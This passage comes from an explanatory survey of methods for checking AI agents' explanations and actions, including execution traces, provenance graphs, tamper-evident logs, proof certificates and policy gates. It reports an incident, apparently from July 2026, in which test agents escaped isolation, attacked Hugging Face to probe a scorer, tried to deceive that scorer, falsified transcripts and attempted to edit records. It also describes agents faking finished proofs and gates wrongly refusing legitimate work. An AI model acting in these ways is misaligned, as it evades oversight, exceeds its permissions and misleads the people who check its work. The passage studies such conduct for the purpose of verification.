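*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also defends reasoning text, arguing that failing to mention a hint is not enough to make reasoning unfaithful, because a network's computation may not translate neatly into a series of steps. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false account, but it is little help to a household whose refusal depended on the part that was left out.

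Developers are also cautious about stated reasons. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness. For its 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5, according to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used tools that read internal states to look for thoughts the model hadn't put into words.

### Acting on reasons and explaining decisions

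If faithfulness is hard to establish, perhaps researchers should judge stated reasons by their actionability, as *From Plausible to Actionable* proposes. An explanation is actionable if it helps people make better-informed decisions and act on them. The paper suggests treating a model's reasons as arguments for a person to evaluate. A medical model, for instance, could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Researchers could then compare the accuracy, time and workload of decisions made with and without the explanations. The paper is an opinion piece and reports no such experiment.

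The paper argues, however, that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that actionability should complement faithfulness rather than replace it. This is in tension with the suggestion that a model's reasons are valuable as arguments, since an argument can be sound regardless of who makes it or why.

The refused claim suggests that each position is right about a different action the household might take. The household can use the pay slip to show that the letter's justification fails, even if the note was the real cause of the refusal. But if it corrects its income and applies again to the same agent, expecting a grant, it is assuming that the letter was faithful.

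Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, sets a stricter standard, though for a different subject, language models' explanations of people's decisions. Wang argues that a model can predict a choice and write a plausible rationale for it without explaining it. For example, a model might correctly predict that someone will turn down a gamble and write a convincing paragraph about fear of losses, when the person was just not paying attention to one of the prizes.

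Wang thinks researchers can claim credit for an explanation only if they specify what it is supposed to identify, such as a preference or a rule of thumb, and show that a weaker system couldn't have passed the same test. One such system is a good predictor combined with a fluent narrator that has no information about the real cause. This standard applies naturally to models that explain themselves. The borrowed explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are close to what that narrator would produce, and they passed most of the test.

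## Can a record of the agent's actions replace its own account?

When a language model explains itself, the model is the only source for the explanation. An execution trace has a second source, because the software that runs the agent writes down each tool call and each result as it happens, whatever the model later writes about them. Suppose a language model handles the whole claim without a rule engine, using tools to open the file, do the sums, look up the limit, record the decision and send the letter. A shortened trace of the refusal might look like this:

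```
1   request         decide this household's claim for food assistance
2   tool input      open the claim file
3   tool output     application form: household of three
                    pay slip: 1,200 dollars every two weeks
                    caseworker's note: recommends refusal
4   tool input      calculate 1,200 × 52 / 12
5   tool output     5,200
6   tool input      look up the income limit for a household of three
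7   tool output     2,900
8   tool input      record the decision: refuse
9   tool output     decision recorded
10  tool input      send letter: "Your monthly income exceeds the limit."
11  tool output     letter sent
12  final response  "I refused the claim because the income is too high."
```

### What the trace settles

The trace shows what the agent read, which tools it called, what they returned and what it sent. The household's adviser could establish from these twelve lines that the agent opened the pay slip, that it entered 52 pay periods into the calculator and that the calculator worked. She would find the mistake by comparing lines 3 and 4. A trace can also disprove part of the agent's own account. If the agent claimed in its final response that it had contacted the employer, a complete log with no such call would show that the claim was false.

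Most traces also contain text that the model wrote while working, such as plans and chain of thought. The log proves that the model wrote this text, but not that the text is true. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agents' records, grades the links in a trace by their source. A link that rests on the model's own statements, such as a citation it wrote or a reason it gave, gets the lowest grade.

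The order of events doesn't establish a cause either. The agent read the caseworker's note before it refused the claim, but it also read the household's size on the application form before refusing, and that doesn't mean the household's size caused the refusal.

### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph adds the connections that a list of events leaves out. In Wang and colleagues' version, some nodes are things with content, such as the pay slip, the figure of 5,200 dollars or a sentence in the letter. Other nodes are events, such as opening the file or running the calculation. Each link has a type that shows how its two nodes are connected. The full scheme has nine types, and the table shows six of them applied to the refusal.

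| Type of link | Example in the refused claim | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The calculation used the numbers 1,200 and 52 | Read the log |
| Generate | The calculation produced 5,200 | Read the log |
| Derive | The agent's "52" came from its reading of the pay slip | Compare the contents and judge whether one came from the other |
| Support | The agency's table backs a limit of 2,900 dollars | Compare the contents and judge whether one justifies the other |
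| Contradict | "Every two weeks" conflicts with 52 pay periods | Compare the contents |
| Depend-on | The refusal depended on the caseworker's note | Run the claim again without the note |

The difference between support and dependence matters most for the note. If the agent refused because of the note, the graph should link the refusal to the note by dependence but not by support, because a recommendation isn't evidence about the household's income. If the agent would have refused at any income, the table of limits supports a sentence in the letter but had no effect on the decision.

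Wang and colleagues recommend that an agency wanting better explanations log each step, then spend the rest of its budget on the ability to replay a run with one element changed and on a written standard for judging whether evidence supports a claim. They argue that logging more detail, perhaps down to individual tokens, would be a poor use of that budget. Dependence is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and even the most detailed log records only what did happen. AgenTracer, one of the systems in the survey, uses replays and deliberately planted faults to find which agent and step caused a failure.

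Checking a graph by replay can take many runs, since each suspected link needs at least one. Even with replays, careful people can draw different graphs of the same run. They may disagree about whether a document that the agent read but didn't need counts as a dependency, or whether a step came from the latest result or from an earlier plan. Researchers have no agreed measure of a graph's accuracy, and none of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalogue tests a complete chain from evidence to action. For now, a provenance graph is more useful for deciding what to check in a disputed case than as a finished explanation.

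### Not every fault in a trace caused the failure

Chaduvula and colleagues took a simpler approach that required no graph. They had a language model, GPT-5, mark faults in agents' traces, and they withheld each run's outcome so that the model couldn't look for faults only in the runs that failed.

Someone using these marks could easily blame the wrong step. In the airline tasks, GPT-5 marked incorrect use of tools more often in successful runs (45 per cent) than in failed ones (32 per cent). It marked poor recovery from errors in about 68 per cent of runs in both groups. The researchers suggest that some tool faults are minor and agents can recover from them.

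Losing track of the current state had the strongest link with failure. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.5 per cent for runs without it. This comparison doesn't establish that the fault reduced the chance of success by 49 per cent, as the paper's summary says, because a difficult task could both confuse the agent and make it fail. The paper notes elsewhere that its conclusions are mostly correlational. To show that a fault mattered in a particular run, someone has to correct it and see whether the outcome changes. Correcting the pay period in the refused claim would remove the stated ground for refusal, but only a replay would show whether the agent then grants the claim.

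### Comparing the agent's behaviour with its evidence

The method that Vineis and colleagues propose looks for a narrower kind of fault, in which an agent treats something as settled although its trace contains no evidence for it, or ignores evidence that the trace does contain. It works as follows:

1. A program converts the log into a standard sequence of steps that keeps the agent's tool inputs apart from the tools' outputs.
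2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements, each small enough to check separately. For the claim, these might include finding the household's size, finding out how often it is paid and looking up the limit.
3. At each step, a language model judges from the agent's next action whether the agent behaves as if a requirement has been met.
4. The same model looks for evidence that the requirement has been met. Internal evidence comes from the agent's own tool inputs and reflections, and external evidence comes from tool outputs and error messages. The model has to cite a specific entry in the trace for each judgment.
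5. An ordinary program checks the citations and throws out any that point to a missing entry or to the wrong kind of entry. An optional check tests whether the cited text really implies that the requirement has been met.
6. A fixed rule turns the three results into a label.
7. A language model puts the finished report into words. It may refer only to what is in the report.

The rule in step 6 is a function of three values:

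$$\gamma_t(r) = f\big(\beta_t(r),\ \epsilon^{\text{int}}_t(r),\ \epsilon^{\text{ext}}_t(r)\big)$$

Here $r$ is a requirement and $t$ is a step. The value $\beta$ records whether the agent acts as if the requirement has been met, and the two values of $\epsilon$ record whether there is internal and external evidence for it. Each is either "satisfied" or "open", which gives eight combinations:

| Agent acts as if met | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
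|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

The first four labels mean the agent's behaviour agrees with the evidence, and the last four mean it doesn't. If the agent applied the limit for three people before anything in the trace gave the household's size, the label would be "ungrounded". If the application form gave the size and the agent still wrote to the household to ask for it, the label would be "missed external evidence".

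The misread pay slip is harder to catch. One requirement is "find out how often the household is paid", and the agent behaves as if it has done this when it starts the calculation in line 4. The pay slip in line 3 states how often the household is paid. This is external evidence, so the label is "externally grounded" or "fully grounded". Both labels mean agreement, even though the agent used the wrong number.

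A more specific requirement, "confirm that the household is paid weekly", would help only a little. The pay slip would no longer count as evidence, but the agent's own "52" still could, and the label would then be "self grounded", which also means agreement. This happens because the method records evidence only as present or absent, with no value for evidence that conflicts with what the agent did. A provenance graph would record such a conflict as a contradiction.

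The report could still help the adviser. The label "self grounded" would show her that only the agent's own text supports the weekly figure, and she could follow the citations to lines 3 and 4 and see the conflict herself. She would learn less about the caseworker's note, because the goal doesn't require the agent to follow a note and so no label would cover it.

### How well the reports matched the traces

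Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions. Three agents answered the same 116 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and two of them also answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. For comparison, they had a language model fill in the whole report in one go, without the intermediate checks. Both versions used the same lightweight model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

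To measure accuracy, a person wrote a reference report for each of 32 traces, working directly from the log. The score is the share of the reference's entries that a generated report got right:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{requirements matched, added up over all steps}}{\text{requirements in the reference, added up over all steps}}$$

Reports made with the full method scored 0.816 on average, and those the model wrote unaided scored 0.061. The full method did better on all 31 traces that had both versions, so the direction of the result is not in doubt despite the small sample. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because an entry counted as wrong if any part of it, including the evidence it cited, differed from a reference written in the researchers' own format. The low score shows that this model couldn't complete a complicated form in one attempt, not that it understood only 6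 per cent of what the agent did.

The full method's score also varied from 0.904 for one agent to 0.644 for another. The lowest score was for an agent from an outside collection whose traces are mostly internal reasoning and don't show explicit calls to external tools. The method may have done worse there because it depends on separating what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.

People also rated the ordinary-language explanations. They judged 46 per cent of the 26 narratives that a model wrote directly from the raw log unfaithful to the trace, and 31 per cent good overall. They rated 97 per cent of the narratives from the full method good overall.

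A language model acting as judge approved far more narratives than people did. Of the 23 directly prompted narratives that both assessed, people rated 22 per cent good overall and the model rated 83 per cent good. The model rejected only three of the 18 that people rejected. An agency that relied on such a judge to screen its explanations would approve most of the bad ones.

The judge was better at spotting unfaithful narratives when it could compare them with the full method's report, catching 10 of the 12 directly prompted narratives that people had judged unfaithful. But going by the published percentages, it also rejected 7 of the 11 that people had accepted, so a person would need to check its warnings.

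Another comparison gave the same narrator the reports that the model had written unaided. People judged 90 per cent of the narratives faithful to the source report, but only 48 per cent sufficiently complete. A refusal letter that accurately summarised a poor summary of the case could have the same weakness.

Question answering suits this method because the goal usually divides into clear requirements. The researchers didn't test it on decisions about people, where some requirements call for judgment and a wrong action can do harm. People checked explanations for only 32 of the 548 traces, and those 32 came from 12 questions. The faithfulness ratings measure whether an explanation agrees with the log, not whether it gives the cause of a decision.

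### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

Investigators of a much larger case had records of both the agents' actions and their written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why.

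METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Each transcript records a single agent's actions and raw chain of thought. The investigators matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could follow a plan from one agent's reasoning to another agent's actions.

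They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were already confident of this, so legitimate solutions would have been little use to them. The attack also grew out of earlier projects to deceive the scorer, and agents wrote in their reasoning and messages that Hugging Face might hold clues about the scorer.

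The agents' actions alone would have been hard to interpret. Before the attack, they had found a general way to produce the answers the test asked for. According to METR, they could have submitted these and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer. The agents' written reasoning explains why they carried on. They had read a paper about the test and wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. An investigator with only the tool calls could easily have missed this belief.

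This is a good reason to keep the chain of thought in the record, even though it may leave out a cause. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the action and result that followed, and flagging any mismatch. The investigators could make similar comparisons at scale because they had the agents' messages, reasoning and actions. The agents also wrote openly about cheating, which makes their stated motive more credible than one that made them look good.

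The records still didn't always show why agents stopped. One agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work appeared to lose interest in the attack because a search it had ordered found nothing useful. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, and METR notes that the agent may just have used up its budget or stopped for another reason. A large group of agents also stopped at the same moment on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down, but they couldn't determine why from the records.

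The investigators call their answers preliminary. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and could check only part of the results. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One described a plainly malicious and deceptive action without making the malice or deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific case of this.

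They also had no access to the model behind the other 95 per cent, which OpenAI had deactivated, so they couldn't rerun those agents with accurate information about the scorer to see whether the agents would still attack. That test would have given much stronger evidence about motive than reading the transcripts.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all in small and obvious tests. The investigators could have missed subtler cases.

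### What protects a log's integrity?

A trace is evidence only if nobody has changed it and nothing important is missing. Wang and colleagues distinguish between records that are only logged, records that are tamper-evident, so that later changes would show, and records that are attested, so that a trusted party or device certifies how they were produced. They found neither of the two stronger protections reported in any of the descriptions of agent-logging systems they compared. Anyone who reads a trace from such a system has to trust whoever holds it, which is a problem for a household when the agency holds the log of its own decision.

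A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to give each entry a hash, a short string that a program computes from the entry's contents. Each hash also covers the one before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is entry $i$, $h_i$ is its hash and $H$ is the hash function. If someone later removed the caseworker's note from line 3, that line's hash and every hash after it would no longer match. The agency could hide the change by recomputing those hashes, so somebody outside the agency needs to keep a copy of the latest one.

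The log should also be kept where the agent can't edit or delete it. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights that probably let them delete or edit the agents' messages, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. The investigators found attempts to change messages but no successful ones, and METR considers it unlikely that the agents altered the record in any way that mattered. An earlier copy in a separate system would have given firmer grounds for that judgment.

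Hashes and separate storage cannot show that a log was complete or correct when it was written, but comparing independent records can help. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Because most transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they had captured a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

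An auditor could check the claims agent in the same way, by comparing its trace with the mail system's list of letters and the database's list of opened files. The household could also use its own independent records. If the agency's log contained a weekly pay slip, the household could produce the original, showing that the pay comes every two weeks.

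## How can an agent's output be made checkable by proof?

To check a log, a household has to compare it with other records, and the agency may hold most of those records. Some outputs are easier to check because they include everything a person needs to confirm them.

### The checker's guarantee

Suppose a program claims that 200 is the largest number that divides both 2,600 and 1,200. With its answer it supplies two more numbers, 1 and −2. Anyone can confirm that 200 divides both figures, and that

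$$1 \times 2{,}600 - 2 \times 1{,}200 = 200$$

Any number that divides both 2,600 and 1,200 also divides the left-hand side, so it must divide 200 and can't be larger than 200. The two extra numbers are a certificate, which is valid whether the program used a textbook method, tried every possibility or guessed. Computer scientists use the term "certifying algorithm" for a program that gives such evidence with every answer.

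In general, let $x$ be the input, $y$ the output, $w$ the certificate and $S$ the specification. A checker is sound if, for every $x$, $y$ and $w$,

$$\text{check}(x, y, w) = \text{accept} \;\Rightarrow\; S(x, y)$$

This formula does not depend on where $y$ and $w$ came from, so the guarantee is the same whether the program that produced them is careful, faulty or built to cheat. But the guarantee applies only to outputs the checker accepts. A rejected output may still be correct, because the fault may lie only in its certificate.

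Necula applied this idea to software in 1997 under the name proof-carrying code. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes it as a method in which an untrusted producer of code supplies a proof that the code satisfies the recipient's safety policy. The paper proposes similar short certificates for AI agents' actions, which a verifier can check without rerunning the agent's computation. Some versions would also hide the underlying data, so an auditor might confirm that a refusal followed from the rules without seeing the household's pay slip.

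Researchers sometimes call reasoning "verified" when no sound checker has tested it. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) have an agent audit its own reasoning for faults such as missing assumptions and circular arguments, then repair the faulty steps before it acts. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of exactly right answers on HotpotQA from 38.3 per cent with ordinary chain of thought to 43.7 per cent. But a language model does the auditing, so when a step passes, it means only that the model found no fault in it.

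There are four main ways to combine a language model or another network with formal checking. A model can translate a problem into a form a solver accepts, supply a proof with its answer, or have its actions checked against a policy. A network can also supply facts to a layer of rules.

### The refused claim as a set of constraints

A solver is a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. To use one on the refused claim, someone first has to write the facts and rules as formulas. This translation from ordinary language into logic or code is called formalisation.

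```
F1  pay = 1,200
F2  periods = 52
F3  size = 3
F4  note = "recommends refusal"
R1  income = pay × periods / 12
R2  if size = 3, then limit = 2,900
R3  refuse if and only if income > limit
```

R3 is stronger here than in the rule engine, which granted any claim that no rule refused. A solver has no such default, so it could never prove that a claim must be granted if R3 only required refusal for a high income.

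To check whether these seven formulas force a refusal, we add an eighth, "do not refuse", and use the solver to test whether all eight can be true together. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no values make all eight true, so refusal follows from the first seven.

The solver can also point out a smaller group of formulas that already conflict. A program can shrink that group by removing one formula at a time and asking again, until every formula left is necessary. For this claim, the facts that remain are:

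```
pay = 1,200      periods = 52      size = 3
```

Together with the three rules, this is the minimal set of facts that forces the refusal. If we remove any one of them, the solver can grant the claim. Without F2, for instance, it can set the number of pay periods to 26, which gives an income of 2,600 dollars. The caseworker's note is not in the set because no rule uses it. If we correct F2 to 26 instead of removing it, the solver proves that the claim must be granted.

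A case can have several minimal sets. If the household had also missed a deadline, and that alone required refusal, the missed deadline would form a second set. A solver that reported only the first set would give an incomplete answer, like the rule-based adviser that gave Peter only one of its two grounds for rejecting laser surgery.

### When a solver derives the answer

In the oldest of these designs, a language model writes the problem in a formal language and a solver works out the answer. Logic-LM (Pan and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes Logic-LM as translating ordinary language into logic and repairing the translation over several attempts. Faithful Chain-of-Thought, also from 2023, takes the same approach, using a deterministic solver.

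The derivation is then the reason for the answer. Like a rule trace, it faithfully shows how the answer follows from the formulas, but it doesn't show what led the model to write "52".

### When a model supplies the proof

A model can also find the answer by any method and attach a proof. *ShannonProver* (2026) describes a system that does this for cryptographic proofs. A language model proposes each step, and a step counts only if a separate program, EasyCrypt, accepts it. When the proof looks finished, the system recompiles the whole file from scratch. It rejects the proof if the file still contains "admit", a command that makes EasyCrypt accept a step without proof.

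These precautions are necessary because a model may declare a proof complete when it isn't. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which concerns proofs about the timing of real-time systems, uses an audit script to compare the structure of the agent's file with that of the original. It doesn't accept the agent's declaration, or even a successful compilation, as evidence. Outside the proof, the agent may add only imports from trusted libraries at the start of the file. Without the audit, an agent could change the theorem to make it easier to prove.

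People still have to trust more than the proof checker. *ProsaBuddy* lists the kernel that checks the proof, the compiler, the permitted proof commands, two libraries, the plug-in that reads the file's structure and the audit script, but not the language model.

Like any verified output, the proof doesn't show how the model found the answer. An agent that refused the claim because of the caseworker's note could afterwards use F1 to R3 to prove that refusal follows, and a sound checker would accept the proof. The household would learn that the recorded facts justify the refusal under the rules, but not that the agent refused because of the note.

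### Checking reasoning written in words

Language models mostly reason in ordinary sentences, which no solver can read. Feng and colleagues built VeriCoT to close this gap. It takes a finished chain of thought and handles each sentence as follows:

1. A language model translates the sentence into a formula. If it can't, VeriCoT marks the sentence "untranslatable".
2. The solver Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts what earlier steps have established. If it does, VeriCoT marks a contradiction.
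3. If there is no contradiction, Z3 tests whether the formula follows from the earlier steps. If it does, VeriCoT accepts it.
4. If it doesn't follow, a language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source documents or common sense. Z3 then tests whether the formula follows with that premise added. If it still doesn't, VeriCoT marks the sentence "ungrounded".

VeriCoT's worked example is a benefits decision. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob. Under the rule, children under 21 who live with a parent receive benefits. One step in the model's reasoning is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, which doesn't follow from his birth year alone. VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step then passes the solver's check.

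Feng and colleagues say that if the model had written "at most 15" instead, VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction. With the premise as they state it, the solver would find only that the step is unsupported, because someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. The difference matters to a person reading the report because a contradiction means that something in the reasoning must be false, whereas an unsupported step may still be true.

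The VeriCoT paper reports tests of the method on three sets of questions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The last column of the table is derived from the paper's other figures.

| Questions | Reasoning that passed (per cent) | Right answers, all cases (per cent) | Right answers, passed (per cent) | Right answers, not passed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, small sets of facts and rules | 45.2 | 75.8 | 94.1 | 61 |
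| BioASQ, biomedical research | 25.3 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 80 |
| SARA, tax law | 15.2 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 79 |

VeriCoT verified few answers on the tax questions, which are the closest to a benefits decision. The model answered 80.0 per cent of them correctly, but only 13.2 per cent of cases had both a correct answer and reasoning that passed the check, so about five in six correct answers went unverified. Answers that failed the check were right almost as often as answers in general, so failure was little evidence of a mistake. An agency that sent every failed case to a person would send 85 per cent of its cases, most of them correct. Failure was much better evidence of a mistake on ProofWriter, where the problems are already closer to logic.

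Most of VeriCoT's coverage came from its search for missing premises. Without that search, only 0.6 per cent of the tax reasoning passed, because people and models leave so much unstated. When the researchers showed the model its errors and let it revise its reasoning, the pass rate on tax law rose to 25.2 per cent, but the answers that passed were slightly less accurate. A newer model might translate more of its reasoning successfully.

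VeriCoT could catch the mistake in the refused claim. It would search the file for a premise to support "the household is paid weekly", find "every two weeks" on a pay slip, and mark the step as ungrounded. This works only if the model that searches for premises reads the slip correctly, which the claims agent failed to do. An optional second model checks whether each premise really comes from the source, so it could also catch a misreading.

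Two later systems refine this approach. *SymDiag* (2026) separates translation errors from reasoning errors, so a badly translated sentence isn't treated as a flaw in the argument. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a solver to score reasoning steps during training. It also rewards steps that add something new, because a model could otherwise pass every check by restating its premises.

### Checking an action before it happens

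An agent's next action is also an output, and a written policy can serve as its specification. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies Necula's idea to tool calls. For each call, a program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the agent's proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate, and requires hotels with a rating of at least 7. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel's rating is 5, so the statement the agent would have to prove is false, and the Airlock blocks the booking without needing any information about the commission. A second hotel, with a rating of 8 and a price of 900 euros, passes.

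The parties no longer have to trust the agent, but they must still trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the formal description of what each tool does. Some conditions need a judgment that no formula can give. The hotel ratings, for example, come from a model and a prompt that both sides choose when they sign, so the proof establishes that the recorded rating is 8 but doesn't guarantee that the family will like the hotel.

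*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) extends this to a whole run. Each action's certificate proves that a required condition held before the action and another held after it. Each action must also begin in the state in which the previous one ended. If $\sigma_i$ is the state before action $i$ and $\sigma'_i$ the state after it, the certificate for the run requires

$$\text{Pre}_i(\sigma_i), \qquad \text{Post}_i(\sigma_i, \sigma'_i), \qquad \sigma_{i+1} = \sigma'_i$$

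The result resembles an execution trace in which every line comes with a proof that it was allowed.

Proofs aren't always necessary. A simpler gate tests each tool call against fixed rules and needs nothing else from the agent. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model turns a written policy into such rules, and the gate relies only on tool results and the user's messages, not on the agent's claims. This precaution wouldn't protect the household, because the 5,200-dollar figure came from a genuine tool, the calculator.

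### Checking a whole plan

A gate can block a forbidden action, but it can't make the agent take a required one. Suppose the agency's policy requires a letter after every refusal. When the agent records a refusal, the gate has no reason to block it, because the letter is supposed to come afterward. If the agent then stops without sending the letter, it makes no further call for the gate to check.

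*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by checking the agent's plan before the agent calls any tool. The agent writes its plan in a small programming language, as a set of stages with conditions for moving between them. Dafny, an automated verifier, then checks that every tool call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible path through it obeys the policy. If a check fails, the agent gets a description of the failure and tries again, up to eight times. In the claim example, the verifier would reject any plan that could end in a refusal without a letter.

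Their main example is an airline's rule that an agent must check that no flight has been flown before it cancels a reservation. In simplified notation:

$$\forall c\ \exists c' :\quad c' \prec c, \quad \text{res}(c') = \text{res}(c), \quad \text{result}(c') = \text{"not flown"}$$

Every cancellation must come after a check that found no flown flights on the same reservation. An incorrect plan in the paper looks up the booking, confirms that the passenger made it within the last 24 hours, and then cancels it. The verifier rejects this plan because the flown-flight check is missing.

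The agent may depart from a verified plan, so Soteria also runs a monitor that checks every call against the same rules and blocks any that break them. After a block, the agent can consult the plan for another way to proceed.

A policy check on a call or a plan shows only why the action was permitted. An agent that refused the claim because of the caseworker's note would still pass if the recorded income was above the limit and the letter went out.

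### How well the policy checks worked

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. The tasks covered airline reservations, retail orders and a set called Toolathlon, which involves long procedures with files and documents. These are the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Tasks | No checks: completed (per cent) | No checks: completed without a violation (per cent) | Soteria: completed without a violation (per cent) | Cost per task, without and with Soteria (dollars) |
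|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0 | 52.0 | 88.0 | 0.32 and 0.80 |
| Retail | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 0.37 and 0.64 |
| Toolathlon | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 0.97 and 0.43 |

No run with Soteria violated a rule, with any of the four models. He and colleagues counted a violation when a run broke one of the formulas that Soteria's monitor enforces, so a working monitor should produce a count of zero. The result doesn't show that the formulas capture the airline's policy, and the researchers corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

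The rise in completed tasks is more informative than the lack of violations, since a monitor could reach zero violations by blocking everything. In the airline and retail tests, the agent completed more tasks while obeying the rules. The Toolathlon results are less encouraging. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 per cent of those tasks without checks, including some where it broke a rule, but only 18.6 per cent with Soteria. Soteria is meant to block completions that break a rule, but an agency would still have to find someone else to do that work.

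Another experiment measured how much each part contributed on the airline tasks. Verifying the plan reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash, and barely changed the number of successful tasks. The monitor removed the remaining violations. With a library of ready-made plans for standard procedures, such as refunds, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

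NOMOS gives a better idea of how many violations get past a gate, because Yu and colleagues counted them against a reference version of the policy rather than the rules their gate enforced. With a 26-billion-parameter model on the same airline tasks, the share of calls that broke the policy, among those that changed something, fell from 66.3 per cent without the gate to 2.6 per cent with it. On the retail tasks it fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. On a more lenient reading of the airline's clause about asking the user for confirmation, the airline rate without the gate was only 36.8 per cent, so the size of the improvement depends partly on how one reads that clause.

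The guarded agent also made about a third as many changes on the airline tasks (116, compared with 353), but it was more likely to complete the same task two, three or four times in a row.

### Rules that refuse legitimate work

A gate enforces a faulty rule exactly as written. The language model in NOMOS turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have started. Another rule would have required the user's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status.

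NOMOS therefore runs an ordinary program over the rules before using them. The program repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the proposed airline rules and 13 per cent of the retail ones because they couldn't have worked. *MANTRA* (2026) looks for related problems with the solver Z3. It encodes the policy checks and a model of the tools as formulas, and Z3 searches for a sequence of calls on which the two conflict.

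Some rules work as written but still do harm by refusing calls they should allow. To find such rules, Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task, and counted how many of its calls each rule would have refused. During development, one rule refused 95.9 per cent of the calls it applied to. In the final airline and retail rule sets, the highest refusal rate was 83.3 per cent, or five calls out of six. That is below the 90 per cent at which NOMOS raises an alarm, and six calls are too few to judge a rule by.

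On a set of ordinary banking tasks, the gate lowered the success rate from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent, though with only 16 tasks this could be chance. One cause was that the policy allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or paid before. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill and the account number appeared only on the bill, the gate refused a proper payment. To avoid replacing one kind of wrong decision with another, a benefits agency that installed a gate would need a quick way for people to get past such refusals.

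The time and money needed for checking vary widely. The NOMOS gate makes a decision in microseconds. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a rival system that uses a language model to approve each change, and their version made simulated conversations 74 per cent longer on average. Soteria more than doubled the cost of an airline task because it has to write and verify a new plan whenever the user sends another message. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough for the whole task, it saved money by preventing wasted steps.

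Preparing the rules also takes people's time. He et al. spent a few hours on the rules for each set of tasks, mostly reading the policy and checking formulas that a model had drafted. The sets had only 24, 33 and 41 formulas, and a benefits code with thousands of clauses and exceptions would take far longer.

### When a network supplies the facts

In the remaining design, a neural network turns raw input into facts, and a layer of rules derives conclusions from them. The claims agent with a rule engine worked this way, so its trace could explain everything except how the model read the pay slip.

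The facts the network produces are usually uncertain. Suppose it reads a blurred pay slip and gives "weekly" a probability of 0.7 and "every two weeks" 0.3. The simplest approach is to keep the more likely reading, but the rule trace then shows "weekly" as a fact and leaves out the uncertainty.

The rule layer can instead carry the probabilities through to the decision. Let $f$ be one possible reading of the file and $R$ the rules. The probability of a refusal is the total probability of the readings from which refusal follows:

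$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sum_{f\,:\,R \cup f\, \models\, \text{refuse}} P(f) = 0.7$$

With this figure, the agency could see that the household's claim depends on one doubtful reading, and a person could look at the slip before the agent sent a letter. The figure is useful only if the network is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 0.7.

### Evidence graphs that combine code and judgment

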